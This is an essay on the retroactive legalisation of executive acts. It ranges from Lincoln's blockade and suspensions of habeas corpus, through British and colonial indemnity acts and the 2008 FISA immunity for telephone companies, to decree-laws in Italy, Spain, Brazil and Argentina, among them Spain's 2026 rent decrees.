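The Supreme Court reviewed the blockade in cases about four ships that the navy had captured before 13 July 1861. Under the law of naval war, a court had to decide whether each ship was a lawful "prize" that its owners had lost. The Hiawatha was a British ship carrying tobacco, and the Brilliante was a Mexican schooner loaded with flour. The Crenshaw and the Amy Warwick belonged to Richmond merchants. The Amy Warwick was returning from Rio de Janeiro with 5,100 bags of coffee, and its captain did not know that there was a war.

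In March 1863, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four in *Preciat et al v. United States (The Prize Cases)*. Justice Robert Grier based the decision mainly on the fact that a war existed. He reasoned that a civil war begins without a declaration, and that the president had to meet it at once, "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name". The war gave the government the right to blockade the enemy's ports, and neutral ships had to respect the blockade. Grier added that the president decides whether a rebellion has grown into a war, and that the blockade proclamation was conclusive evidence that it had. This is a weak form of review, because the judges accepted the disputed order as proof of the facts that justified it.

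Grier then gave a second reason in case the first failed. If Lincoln had needed Congress's approval, the act of 6 August had supplied it and would "perfectly cure the defect". He cited the Latin maxim that a ratification applies retroactively and equals a command. He avoided conceding that the act had been necessary. He quoted it somewhat carelessly, replacing the words that limited it to the army, the navy and the militia with "&c." An order to the navy to blockade a coast probably falls within those limits, but the Court never made that argument.

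Justice Samuel Nelson, joined by Taney and two others, dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Prize Cases*. He argued that the president could use troops and ships to suppress an insurrection, but only Congress could create a legal state of war, in which peaceful citizens of a rebel state become enemies and lose their property. Congress had done that on 13 July, so he considered earlier captures void. He thought later ratification could not validate them, because it would make trade illegal that had been lawful when the ships sailed. Nor did he think the emergency justified an exception, since Congress could meet within thirty days if the country's safety demanded it, though Lincoln had allowed eighty.

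The government's lawyers had a precedent. Britain had seized Dutch ships in 1803 and confiscated them after declaring war. Nelson answered that the British government held the war power when it made the seizures, while Lincoln did not. Grier answered the objection about retroactive punishment by saying it might carry weight in a criminal trial but not in a court dealing with captures at sea.

The majority's first reason may well be right, and if it is, the Court did not need the ratification to decide the case. If it is wrong, Nelson's argument on the second is stronger. Private law does not let a late approval take away rights that other people already hold, as the shipowners did. Ratification deprived them of the warning in the act of 13 July, which gave owners in the rebel states fifteen days after a presidential proclamation before the navy could take their ships as forfeit. Lincoln did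 not issue that proclamation until 16 August, and the navy had held the Amy Warwick since 10 July.

### The Habeas Corpus Act of 1863

The suspensions continued although Congress had not approved them. In September 1861 the army arrested a Maryland congressman and about a third of the state's legislature. A year later Lincoln suspended the writ of habeas corpus across the whole country for people in military custody. Meanwhile, former prisoners began to sue. Simon Cameron, Lincoln's first secretary of war, was arrested in connection with a suit for false imprisonment.

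Thaddeus Stevens, a Republican leader in the House, introduced a bill in December 1862 to indemnify the president and everyone who had acted for him. The Senate replaced it with a text that did not suggest that Lincoln's suspensions of habeas corpus had been lawful. The final act of 3 March 1863 authorised the president to suspend the writ for the rest of the rebellion. Officers sued or prosecuted over arrests, including arrests made before the act, could use his orders as a defence and move their cases from state to federal courts. Senate Democrats filibustered the bill overnight, but the presiding officer declared it passed after a quick voice vote while they believed they still held the floor.

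The drafters deliberately changed the wording from the president "shall be" authorised to the president "is" authorised. Duelholm cites the historian George Sellery, who concluded from this change and the long delay that Congress mainly wanted to avoid denying that Lincoln had held the power all along. Nearly two years after Merryman's arrest, Congress still had not said whether the arrest was legal.

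The act also gave prisoners some protection. It required the secretaries of state and war to send the courts lists of the people they were holding, and judges had to free anyone on a list whom the next grand jury did not charge and who swore loyalty. But the lists were due only "as soon as practicable". The War Department said its records were incomplete, and Duelholm finds no sign that the lists ever arrived. Unlike the officers, who could use their protection without anyone's help, the prisoners depended on the administration that had locked them up.

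### Judgement or endorsement

Congress knew much more about the soldiers Lincoln had raised than about the people the army had detained. Lincoln had called for the soldiers in public proclamations that gave exact numbers, and he told Congress that he might have lacked the authority to do so. He also assured Congress that the army had used its power to suspend habeas corpus "very sparingly," but he gave no names, numbers or reasons, and he did not mention that he had extended the power to New York two days earlier. Polk told the Senate that he did not know whether Merryman was still in prison.

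Congress also chose which measures to approve. It ratified the army measures but not the suspensions of habeas corpus, and Sherman, Latham and Trumbull explained their doubts in open debate. Congress could also attach conditions. On 15 July the Senate voted 23 to 18 to let the government shrink the enlarged army within a year of the war's end, according to Voteview's *37th Congress > Senate > Vote 53*.

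By August, Congress could hardly have refused to ratify Lincoln's measures. On 13 July it had voted $5.76 million to pay the militia and volunteers he had already called up, more than three weeks before it declared that he had called them up lawfully. Rejecting section 3, which contained that declaration, would have thrown doubt on the enlistments of tens of thousands of men without ending the war, since the Confederates were fighting too. Edward Baker of Oregon, a friend of the president, offered "to ratify whatever needs ratification" and proposed giving Lincoln half a million men and $500 million, more than the 400,000 men and $400 million he had asked for.

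The suspensions of habeas corpus continued even though Congress withheld its approval. No rule made them lapse if Congress failed to agree, so stopping them would have required a law, probably passed over Lincoln's veto. The July extension is especially hard to defend as an emergency measure, because legislators were arriving in the capital and the territory was friendly. Duelholm thinks Lincoln could almost certainly have had Congress's permission if he had waited.

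Congress was fairly independent of Lincoln, since its members did not depend on him for their seats and several Republicans resisted him. But most of the members who would have spoken for the blockaded states had left, and the British and Mexican owners of captured ships had no representatives. The courts were more detached, though perhaps not fully so while the fighting lasted. According to Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases*, all five justices who upheld the blockade ruled against the government in *Ex parte Milligan* in 1866, after the war had ended. In that case the Court held that the president could not try civilians before military tribunals where the ordinary courts were open.

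Lincoln suffered no consequences, but the merchants lost their ships and the prisoners lost the chance to sue the officers who had held them. Latham, who refused to approve two of the measures, said he would have voted to impeach Lincoln if he had not taken the others.

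## Removing legal liability after the fact: indemnity acts and telecom immunity

The British Parliament had passed indemnity acts many times before Congress protected Lincoln's officers from lawsuits in 1863. A. V. Dicey gave the standard account of the practice in his lectures on the English constitution, published in 1885. He called it "the legalisation of illegality" and thought it showed Parliament's supreme power more plainly than anything else. Many of these acts were routine. Between 1727 and 1828, Parliament passed one almost every year to protect Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) who had taken municipal office without first taking the Church's sacrament.

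A legislature can spare an official from paying damages by making his act lawful, by shielding him from lawsuits, or by paying the damages itself, and each method has different effects. Suppose a magistrate jails a merchant for a month without authority, and a jury would award the merchant £500. If Parliament makes the arrest lawful, the merchant has no claim and the next magistrate has a precedent. If Parliament only shields the magistrate from lawsuits, the merchant still cannot sue him, but the arrest remains a wrong and the state may decide to compensate the merchant for it. If Parliament pays the magistrate's damages, as Congress did for Captain Little, the merchant keeps his judgement and receives his £500 from the taxpayer.

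### Dicey's uncertain indemnity

An official who stays within his legal duty, such as a mayor who puts down a riot with no more force than necessary, needs no indemnity. But a magistrate who fears an invasion and locks up people he merely suspects of disloyalty has broken the law, even if the arrests turn out to be useful. Dicey thought the magistrate might be doing his moral duty. No court would punish him for leaving the suspects alone, so he takes a legal risk he could have avoided.

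Parliament sometimes encouraged officials to take this risk by suspending habeas corpus. A suspension act stopped certain prisoners from demanding a speedy trial or release, but it did not make their arrests lawful. Once the act expired, the prisoners could sue or prosecute the people who had held them. Parliament passed such an act in 1794, renewed it every year until 1801, and then indemnified those who had arrested suspected traitors since February 1793. Dicey admitted that suspending habeas corpus when officials expected an indemnity gave the government arbitrary power.

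Dicey thought officials still had reasons to be careful. Parliament might refuse an indemnity if the public suspected gross abuse, and officials could not know its terms in advance. The 1801 act covered arresting and detaining suspects, but Dicey thought an official who had treated a political prisoner with reckless cruelty would still have faced trial. An indemnity was also a statute that judges would interpret, and Dicey expected English judges to read it narrowly.

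The first of these reasons is weak, partly on Dicey's own evidence. He wrote that the expectation of an indemnity after a suspension "has not been disappointed", and that a lawbreaker who acted in good faith at a time of national danger could "confidently count" on one. Perhaps he meant that only honest officials could be confident, not cruel or corrupt ones. That rule would deter the right people, but only if somebody found out who was honest. Parliament never refused an indemnity in the major British cases from 1766 to 1944, though the wording of the acts varied, as did how much Parliament knew when it passed them.

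### A grain embargo and a banking panic

In September 1766, after a poor harvest and food riots, the Earl of Chatham's government stopped ships from leaving Britain with grain. The law allowed exports at the prices of the time, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to suspend laws without the consent of Parliament, which was in recess. Lord Camden, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that the embargo was at worst a tyranny of forty days.

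The government's first bill protected the officials who had enforced the embargo but not the ministers who had advised it, because the ministers maintained that they had done nothing illegal. The opposition insisted on including them, since a minister who accepted protection also accepted that he had broken the law. Parliament agreed to include them. The act acknowledged that the order had no legal justification, and it covered only that order.

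In 1857 Parliament passed an indemnity act to protect the Bank of England, which was then a private company. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited the notes that the Bank could issue without gold to back them. In November 1857 a financial panic spread from the United States, and the Bank was running out of notes to lend. On 12 November the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, wrote to the directors that if the Bank had to exceed the limit, the ministers would ask Parliament for an indemnity, provided that the Bank charged borrowers at least 10 per cent interest. The Bank made £2 million of extra notes available for lending, but less than half of that reached the public. The act, passed in December, protected the Bank for that issue and allowed more for a limited time.

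Dicey's uncertainty would have been harmful here. The letter was meant to convince lenders that the Bank would break the law if it had to, and it would have failed if the directors had expected to be ruined for doing so. Governments sent similar letters in 1847 and 1866, and each time the news calmed the market before the Bank needed to exceed the limit. The method was reasonably safe because the letters were public, anyone could check how far the Bank had gone over the limit, and the Bank could withdraw the extra notes later.

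### Jamaica

In October 1865 a crowd burned the courthouse at Morant Bay, in eastern Jamaica, in a riot that killed 18 people. The governor, Edward John Eyre, declared martial law in the surrounding county but not in Kingston, the main town. Over the following weeks the forces putting down the rebellion killed 439 people, flogged about 600 and burned about 1,000 houses, according to Handford's *Edward John Eyre and the Conflict of Laws*. Eyre had one of his fiercest critics, the assembly member George William Gordon, arrested and shipped from Kingston into the area under martial law. A court martial led by a junior lieutenant sentenced Gordon to death, largely on evidence that an ordinary court would not have admitted.

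A week later the same ship carried Alexander Phillips, a black resident who lived on his own means, to Morant Bay. His captors flogged him and eventually released him without trial.

The assembly took up an indemnity bill on 7 November and passed it within three days, and Eyre himself assented to it. It protected everyone who had acted in good faith to put down the rebellion after the declaration of martial law. The assembly had held no inquiry, and it was hardly independent. Only 1,799 white men, out of a population of about 450,000, had registered to vote for it in 1863, and many of them believed that Eyre had saved their lives.

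The British government sent a royal commission to investigate. It sat for 51 days and reported in June 1866. The commissioners praised Eyre for ending the rebellion quickly but found the punishments excessive, and the Colonial Secretary dismissed him. The Jamaica Committee, a group of politicians and writers whose leaders included the philosopher John Stuart Mill, wanted him tried for murder. Dicey was one of its subscribers.

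Eyre escaped a criminal trial because magistrates and a grand jury, the panel that decided whether a case should go to trial, refused to send him to one, not because of the indemnity act. *Responsible government in the Dominions* explains that a colonial indemnity could not block a prosecution under a statute of the British Parliament, and that such statutes allowed trials in England for crimes that officials committed abroad. But country magistrates would not issue a warrant for Eyre, and the grand jury declined to charge him in 1868. Another grand jury had already declined to charge two of his officers.

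Phillips had sued Eyre in England for assault and false imprisonment in November 1867, while the prosecutions were still going on. The politician Charles Buxton, who had left the committee over the prosecutions, offered him money to drop the case, but Phillips refused. His lawyers argued that a Jamaican statute could not remove a right to sue in England, and that a governor could not pardon himself by assenting to a law. The Court of Queen's Bench rejected both arguments in *Phillips v Eyre* in 1869, and the appeal judges agreed in 1870. Justice Willes reasoned that the legislature could have authorised the necessary measures beforehand and could therefore "adopt and ratify like acts when done". He also held that a person could not sue in England over an act abroad if it was justifiable under the law of the place where it happened. The indemnity act had made Phillips's treatment justifiable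 in Jamaica, so it defeated his claim in England.

Willes was applying the rule from agency law that people can ratify whatever they could have authorised. The assembly's act required good faith, which made it look limited. But Phillips challenged the act's legal effect, so the judges never heard evidence on whether the men who flogged him had met that requirement, and he lost without any court deciding whether the act applied to him.

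Other colonial legislatures removed even that appearance of a limit. After the Boer War, the Cape and Natal protected only acts officers had done in good faith. But when Natal passed an indemnity after a rebellion in 1906, it treated everything its officials had done as done in good faith, so victims could not overcome the indemnity by proving bad faith. *Responsible government in the Dominions* records severe criticism of this in both England and South Africa.

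South Africa's Indemnity Act of 1961 protected the government and police from claims over the Sharpeville shootings. On 21 March 1960, police there fired on a crowd protesting against the laws that forced black South Africans to carry passes. They killed 69 people, many of them shot in the back. After the injured and bereaved began claiming damages, Parliament barred civil and criminal proceedings against the government, its officers and anyone acting on their authority, for acts done in good faith to suppress disorder. It backdated the protection to the day of the shootings and left any payment to the victims to the government's discretion. British statutes had used similar good-faith wording, but the South African act stopped claims by people who could not vote the government out.

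### Britain between 1920 and 1944

The British Indemnity Act of 1920 limited lawsuits over what officials had done during the First World War. The Solicitor-General, Sir Ernest Pollock, told MPs that the bill covered soldiers, salvage officers and courts in captured German colonies, where British forces had not always followed German law. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, people could still sue over contracts within a year of the war's end, over patents, and over negligence, such as an accident involving an army car, and the Crown could still prosecute anyone at any time.

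The army had sometimes assigned officers of the wrong rank to courts martial. The bill protected those officers from being sued but did not make the sentences valid, so a convicted soldier could still challenge his. For wartime bans on imports, which a judge had found illegal, Pollock instead asked Parliament to make the bans themselves lawful.

The bill's weakness was that only the government could prosecute, so an official's own employer decided whether to charge him. Several MPs wanted to reject the bill because it would prevent trials over the massacre at Amritsar, where in April 1919 troops under British command had fired on an unarmed crowd and killed hundreds. Pollock answered that India had already passed its own indemnity act covering that period, though he did not know its terms. When one of these MPs asked whether Parliament could still impeach those responsible, he replied, "I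 really do not know what is impeachment."

The 1923 act was much better. Regulations made under a 1920 statute had let the Home Secretary detain people suspected of endangering order in Ireland. In early 1923 he used them to arrest people in Britain and send them to be interned in the new Irish Free State, which was fighting a civil war. The Court of Appeal ruled this illegal because the power had ended when the Free State came into being on 6 December 1922. Lord Salisbury, presenting the indemnity bill to the Lords, called the illegality only a mistake about timing, according to Hansard (1923). That understates it, since the government had no legal power to imprison these people.

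The act protected the Home Secretary and those who had acted on his orders, but only for what they had already done. It entitled the people they had interned to compensation from special tribunals, on the scale a court would have used for the same wrong. The original bill would have wiped out the consequences of the illegal arrests, but the Commons narrowed it considerably, mostly because of the opposition. Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, supported the final version, arguing that the minister had taken legal advice and made an honest mistake. He also proposed a resolution, which Salisbury accepted, that the government must not imprison people without trial unless Parliament had specially authorised it.

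Unlike in Jamaica, a court had already ruled on the arrests, so Parliament knew exactly what it was excusing; the victims got money; and the law that had restrained the government stayed as it was. The minister paid nothing, so the act would have deterred a successor only through embarrassment. Whether that was enough depends on whether his mistake was honest, but Salisbury, who praised the minister's courage, declined to discuss the evidence against the internees because some of them were facing trial.

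At the other extreme, officials failed to put regulations before Parliament. A 1941 act let the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, reorganise 1,600 local fire brigades into one National Fire Service by regulation. He had to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as possible, and either House could then annul them within 28 sitting days. Morrison made the main regulations in August 1941, but nobody put them before Parliament until July 1944. Each official had assumed that another would do it, and they repeated the mistake with 18 sets of amendments. One of Morrison's staff eventually noticed the mistake.

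Morrison apologised to the Commons and asked it to treat the regulations as having been properly presented all along. He argued that the service would have existed in the same form anyway, so nobody had suffered an injustice (Hansard, 1944). The D.C. Circuit accepted the same argument about the Federal Election Commission, but it is more convincing here because MPs had openly debated the fire service and its disciplinary code in 1941. Still, the missing step was Parliament's only formal chance to object. The Speaker ruled that MPs could not discuss the regulations' merits in the debate on the bill, although they could move separately to annul them.

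Most later indemnities in Britain were of this sort. In 1974 the government listed eleven acts passed since 1945 to protect members of either House (Hansard, 1974). Nine covered MPs who had sat in the Commons while disqualified, for instance because they held a paid public post. The other two covered ministers who had failed to put regulations before Parliament properly. The government believed that none of the breaches had been deliberate, so these acts cannot show whether Dicey's uncertainty restrains officials who break the law on purpose.

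### The telephone companies

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that President George W. Bush had allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court first. Bush had secretly started the program in October 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, and it relied on telephone companies for access to their networks.

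Customers sued the companies, and about forty suits ended up before Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco. In the best known, *Hepting v. AT&T*, a retired technician named Mark Klein described equipment in an AT&T building that copied internet traffic into a locked room the NSA controlled. The government asked Walker to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets. He refused in July 2006, and the government appealed.

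The law already protected a company that had helped without a warrant if the Attorney General had certified in writing that no warrant was needed and that the government had met all the legal requirements. The Senate Intelligence Committee read the government's letters to the companies and reported in 2007 that they all stated that the president had authorised the program. All but one also stated that the Attorney General had found it lawful. The exception, which covered less than sixty days, instead cited the White House counsel, the president's own lawyer. It dated from the spring of 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders, including Deputy Attorney General James Comey, had refused to endorse part of the program.

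Congress settled the matter in the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified any one of several things. One was that the company had not helped at all. Another was that it had helped with a program that the president had authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks, after receiving a written request stating that the president had authorised it and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The act did not specify who must have determined this, so the letter from the White House counsel was enough.

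The judge could reject the certification only if "substantial evidence" did not support it. This is a low standard, met by evidence that a reasonable person could accept even if the judge would have decided differently. In practice, Walker had to check whether the letters existed and met the description, but not whether the surveillance was legal or whether the companies had reasonably believed that it was. If the Attorney General declared that publicity would harm national security, Walker had to examine the papers without the plaintiffs, and his public ruling could not disclose which ground the Attorney General had used. A customer could therefore lose without learning whether the company had helped the NSA.

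The House passed the act by 293 votes to 129 and the Senate by 69 to 28. Before passing it, the Senate voted 66 to 32 against removing the immunity, and 56 to 42 against Senator Jeff Bingaman's proposal to pause the suits until the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, had investigated the program. The act ordered that investigation and gave the inspectors general a year to finish it, so Congress granted the immunity before it had the findings. Senator Russ Feingold, who sat on the intelligence committee, complained that most of his colleagues had never been briefed on the program.

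Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. In December 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissals. The plaintiffs had argued that letting the Attorney General choose whether to certify gave him Congress's lawmaking power, and that it was unfair for a member of the administration they accused to decide the case on secret evidence. The judges held that Congress had set a clear enough standard for the Attorney General to apply, and that the plaintiffs had received a fair hearing on whether the certification met it. They noted that the act did not protect the government, and on the same day they revived a suit against the NSA itself, *Jewel v. NSA*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' cases in 2012.

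### Should the companies have paid?

The case for immunity is that the companies had done what the government asked after a terrorist attack, and the government had told them in writing that it was legal. They could not check this because the legal opinions were secret, and they could not defend themselves properly in court because the government claimed that even admitting their part in the program would reveal state secrets. Federal law sets minimum damages for each person illegally monitored. If a court had awarded the FISA minimum of $1,000 to each of a million customers, a company would have owed $1 billion for relying on the Attorney General. Companies might then have refused even lawful requests in the next emergency.

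This is largely persuasive about the money, but much less so about the dismissal of the suits. Congress had required written certification so that a company would have a reason to insist on it, and large companies have lawyers who can check the letters they receive. Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, refused the NSA's request for customers' call records because the agency offered no court order, according to the lawyer for its former chief executive. Immunity for the others gave companies reason to think that a letter citing the president's approval would probably be enough, whatever the statute required. The comparison with the Bank of England in 1857 fails here because the Bank relied on a letter that everyone could read, and Parliament knew exactly how far the Bank had gone when it approved the breach.

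The suits were also the best chance of making the facts public, because the plaintiffs could have demanded documents and questioned witnesses under oath. The inspectors general, by contrast, could not compel former officials to talk, and John Yoo, the former attorney general John Ashcroft and several others declined. The public version of the inspectors general's report, in July 2009, criticised the Justice Department for at first leaving the legal analysis to a single lawyer, Yoo, but did not name the companies. More came out in June 2013, when the Guardian published a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Edward Snowden had leaked.

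Suits against the government instead also failed. An Islamic charity and its lawyers won damages before Judge Walker for illegal surveillance, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that FISA did not allow such damages claims against the government. In 2021 the same court upheld the dismissal of the Jewel case because the plaintiffs could not prove, without secret evidence, that the NSA had collected their communications. The case ended in June 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

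Congress could have protected the companies without ending the suits. Earlier in 2008 the Senate had voted down a proposal by Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse to make the government the defendant in place of the companies. That would have worked much like the British act of 1923, with the state answering for a wrong it had asked others to commit. The suits might still have failed, since the government would have pleaded state secrets, as it did in the Jewel case. But a judge would have had to decide whether those secrets justified ending them, instead of checking whether the companies had the right letters.

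## Decrees that lapse unless parliament converts them

Lincoln's suspensions of habeas corpus continued without Congress's approval because no rule made them lapse. Several countries now have such a rule for emergency legislation. In Italy, Spain and Brazil, the government can issue a decree-law, which has the force of a statute from the start but lapses unless parliament approves it within a fixed time. Italians call the approving vote conversion, because it turns a temporary decree into ordinary law. The default rule, which determines what happens to a measure if the legislature does nothing, differs a great deal between countries.

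| Measure | Time limit for a vote | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|
| Italian decree-law | 60 days | It lapses and loses effect from the start |
| Spanish decree-law | 30 working days | The constitution requires a vote |
| Brazilian provisional measure | 60 days, with one extension to 120 | It lapses |
| English Covid regulations | 28 days, leaving out long adjournments | They lapse |
| Argentine emergency decree (2006 law) | None | It stays in force |
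| US national emergency | None | It stays in force if the president renews it each year |

### Three versions of the deadline

Article 77 of the Italian constitution lets the government issue a decree-law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. Both houses of parliament must convert it into law within sixty days, and they can amend it when they do. If they don't convert it, it is treated as if it had never existed. For example, if a decree cuts a tax bill by €100 and then lapses, the taxpayer owes the €100 again unless parliament passes a separate law to settle what happened while the decree was in force.

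In Spain, under Article 86, only the lower house, the Congress of Deputies, votes on a decree-law. It must accept or reject the whole text, but after accepting a decree it can also process it as a bill, which members can amend. Decrees may not "affect" citizens' constitutional rights, but the Constitutional Court reads that word so narrowly that a decree expropriating private property passed this test. Doménech Pascual, a professor of administrative law at Valencia, calls this reading shocking in *Los efectos jurídicos de los decretos-leyes no convalidados* (2026). He also points out that the constitution leaves open which of a decree's effects survive if Congress rejects it. Its word for approval is "validation", which implies that the decree was defective until then, while its word for rejection is "repeal", which implies that the decree was valid law.

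Brazil's rule on past effects is nearly the reverse of Italy's. When a provisional measure expires, Congress has sixty days to decide how to treat the legal relations formed under it. If Congress does not act, the expired measure continues to govern them. A Brazilian president can therefore keep most of what a measure did while it was in force, even if Congress rejects it or never votes on it.

### Who needs the majority

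When decrees lapse by default, the government has to find a majority to keep them in force. Argentina put that burden on the opposition in 2006 with a law under which an emergency decree stands until both houses reject it. In December 2023, President Javier Milei issued a decree of more than 300 articles deregulating much of the economy. The Senate rejected it the following March by 42 votes to 25, but the lower house did not vote, so the decree stayed in force. The two houses did not jointly reject any president's decree until September 2024.

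American national emergencies are even harder to end. After the Senate committee's report on near-continuous emergency, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. In a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use such resolutions to change people's legal position. Congress then amended the act so that the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency.

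In February 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to spend more on a wall than Congress had granted. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Under Italy's rule he would have needed a majority in each house to keep the emergency, and he had a majority in neither. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force by sustaining the president's veto.

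The English Covid regulations would lapse unless Parliament approved them, but this made little difference. Ministers imposed the first lockdown through regulations that took effect on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament rose for Easter. Both Houses had to approve them within 28 days, but the count stopped while Parliament was away, and the Commons approved them on 4 May, 39 days after they took effect. In June MPs debated two sets of amendments when a newer set was already in force. The government had a majority of about 80 and the opposition supported the lockdown, so ministers ran almost no risk of defeat by holding votes late. Ministers promised earlier votes on major national measures, where possible, only after their own backbenchers threatened to rebel in September. On 4 November the Commons approved the second lockdown by 516 to 38, a day before it began.

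### How often parliaments refuse

Italy has the strictest default, but its parliament rarely rejects a decree. According to an opposition motion from the spring of 2026, the government had issued 126 decree-laws in the three and a half years since Giorgia Meloni took office. Twelve had lapsed and seven were still before parliament, which leaves 107 that became law. A lapse does not always mean that parliament rejected the decree, because governments often let a decree expire after moving its contents into the law that converts another.

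*Conversione di decreti-legge al 13 luglio 2026* (Camera dei deputati, 2026), a list published by Italy's lower house, records 117 conversions from November 2022 to early July 2026. In 65 of them the government called a confidence vote in at least one house. A government that loses such a vote has to resign, so members of the majority must choose between accepting the decree and bringing down their own government. In 115 of the 117, each house dealt with the text only once. The second house must have accepted the text unchanged, since any change would have sent it back for another reading. Italian scholars call this de facto single-chamber government.

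The first house does have some influence. A companion list, Camera dei deputati's *Riepilogo emendamenti approvati nella conversione di decreti-legge al 13 luglio 2026* (2026), shows 123 amendments to a single 2023 decree on spending European recovery money, so parliament was clearly rewriting that decree. The government's own supporters can change a good deal this way, but stopping a decree is much harder for anyone.

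In Brazil, 74 per cent of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's 2023 provisional measures had expired by the end of the year, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). Congress approved only 16 per cent of them in the first eleven months, compared with close to 70 per cent in his first two terms. The government had plainly lost control of Congress's agenda. But many of the measures expired before anyone had judged them, while the leaders of the two houses were quarrelling over the committees that examine them. Some measures also achieve their purpose before they expire. For example, a measure that releases emergency money can lapse without any loss to the government once ministries have spent the money.

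Spain's Congress used to reject decrees very rarely. Doménech Pascual counts 4 rejections among the 576 decrees of the constitution's first four decades, one of which happened because deputies voted wrongly by mistake. From 2019 to early May 2026, Congress rejected 9 of 155, or about 6 per cent. He attributes the increase to the lack of a reliable majority for any party and to the way governments have responded. They have packed popular and unpopular measures into one enormous "omnibus" decree, knowing that Congress must accept or reject it as a whole.

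The omnibus decree of December 2024 ran to 140 pages. It raised pensions, kept thousands of self-employed people in a simplified tax scheme, and gave a state-owned mansion in Paris to the Basque Nationalist Party, whose votes the government needed. Congress rejected all of it on 22 January 2025. Six days later the government issued a new decree with the pension rise and the same clause about the mansion, and Congress approved it. A majority may well accept a clause it would reject in a separate bill if refusing would take money from pensioners. The first rejection made the government negotiate and drop some measures, but it also temporarily removed many measures that most deputies wanted.

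Such a refusal can harm ordinary people. On 27 January 2026 Congress rejected another omnibus decree, largely because it suspended evictions of vulnerable tenants for another year. Before the government reissued the suspension on 3 February, courts in Murcia and Barcelona held that it had ended and allowed evictions to go ahead. Congress rejected the reissued decree on 26 February.

### The rent decree of March 2026

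After this the government tried separating the measures. On 20 March 2026, in response to the economic effects of the war in Iran, it issued a 143-page omnibus decree and a separate four-page decree on rents. It expected parliament not to convert the second and did not want to endanger the first.

The short decree, *Real Decreto-ley 8/2026, de 20 de marzo, de medidas en el alquiler* (BOE, 2026), let tenants whose lease on a main home was due to end before 31 December 2027 ask for an extension of up to two years on the same terms. The landlord had to accept, with a few exceptions, such as needing the home to live in. The decree also limited most annual rent rises to 2 per cent. It took effect on 22 March.

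Because the decree might not last, Gabriel Rufián, who leads the Catalan party ERC in Congress, told tenants in Catalonia to send their landlords certified letters at once (El Cronista, 2026). The trade union federation CCOO advised in *Prórroga extraordinaria de contratos de arrendamiento y su incidencia futura* (2026) that tenants could defend a request made while the decree was in force, even if Congress later rejected it. Congress rejected the decree on 28 April by 177 votes to 166, with 5 abstentions (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

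The legal effect of the letters depends on which theory of rejection a judge accepts. Suppose two tenants wrote to their landlords on 25 March, one with a lease ending on 10 April and the other with a lease ending on 30 June.

On the strictest theory, rejection cancels the decree from its first day, as in Italy, so neither tenant has an extension. The first has been living since 10 April on a lease that had in fact ended. *Medidas extraordinarias ante el contexto internacional* (Andersen, 2026) describes the two readings that lawyers have actually been arguing about. On the narrower reading, an extension survives only if it had begun before 28 April, so only the first tenant keeps their home. On the broader reading, the landlord was bound on receiving the letter, so both tenants keep their extensions. If each landlord could have charged a new tenant €300 a month more, each two-year extension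 is worth €7,200.

Julio González García, another professor of administrative law, takes the broader view that a tenant who asked in time acquired a property right, which became part of the contract and which Congress could not remove. Consumer groups agreed, according to El Cronista. Supporters of this view point out that the constitution uses the term "repeal", which normally works only for the future, and that Spain's drafters knew the Italian rule and did not copy it. Opponents reply that a temporary measure should have only temporary effects, because otherwise the government could do as it likes for a month without parliamentary control.

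Doménech Pascual thinks that both sides are too rigid and that the answer should depend on the case. He finds the drafting argument weak because the constitution uses legal words loosely elsewhere. He also rejects the suggestion that Congress can always fix any problems afterwards with a retroactive law, because such a law takes time and the government has many ways to obstruct it. In one recent case, the committee that runs Congress extended the deadline for amendments to a bill 71 times. By the time a law passed, people might have relied on the decree for so long that judges would protect them.

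This last point seems to me decisive against the broader view, at least for extensions that had not begun. If a letter is enough, a government without a majority can grant two-year rights within a month, and Congress can then only stop new applications. Tenants who wrote on 25 March also knew, or could easily have known, that the decree might lapse. The first tenant has a better claim, because that tenant may have turned down another flat by the time Congress voted.

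Andersen describes another argument for landlords, that the decree was unconstitutional from the outset because ministers knew it would fail. On this account, the only urgency was tactical, and the government sacrificed the rent decree to save its companion decree. The argument is poor because putting the rent measures in a separate decree let Congress vote on them separately, and a court that struck the decree down for that reason would encourage governments to return to omnibus decrees.

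### Asking again

Pablo Bustinduy, the minister responsible, promised after the vote to try again as many times as necessary. In late September 2026 the government issued two more housing decrees. Congress rejected both on Friday 2 October, and thousands of people demonstrated that weekend. On Monday the cabinet met to dissolve parliament and call elections, and on Tuesday it approved the two decrees again (Santesteban Silanes, 2026, *El Gobierno aprueba los dos decretos ley de vivienda*).

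The preamble to one of them, BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 28/2026, de 6 de octubre* (2026), cites Congress's rejection as one of the things that had made the situation worse, and so as a reason to repeat the measure. The government had also made some changes to the text. Because parliament was dissolved, the decrees went to a standing committee of deputies, which takes over between parliaments. On 12 November the committee approved the decree on affordable housing by 35 votes to 34 and rejected the one on automatic lease renewals, according to Zahinos González's *La Diputación Permanente del Congreso aprueba el decreto de vivienda del gobierno* (2026).

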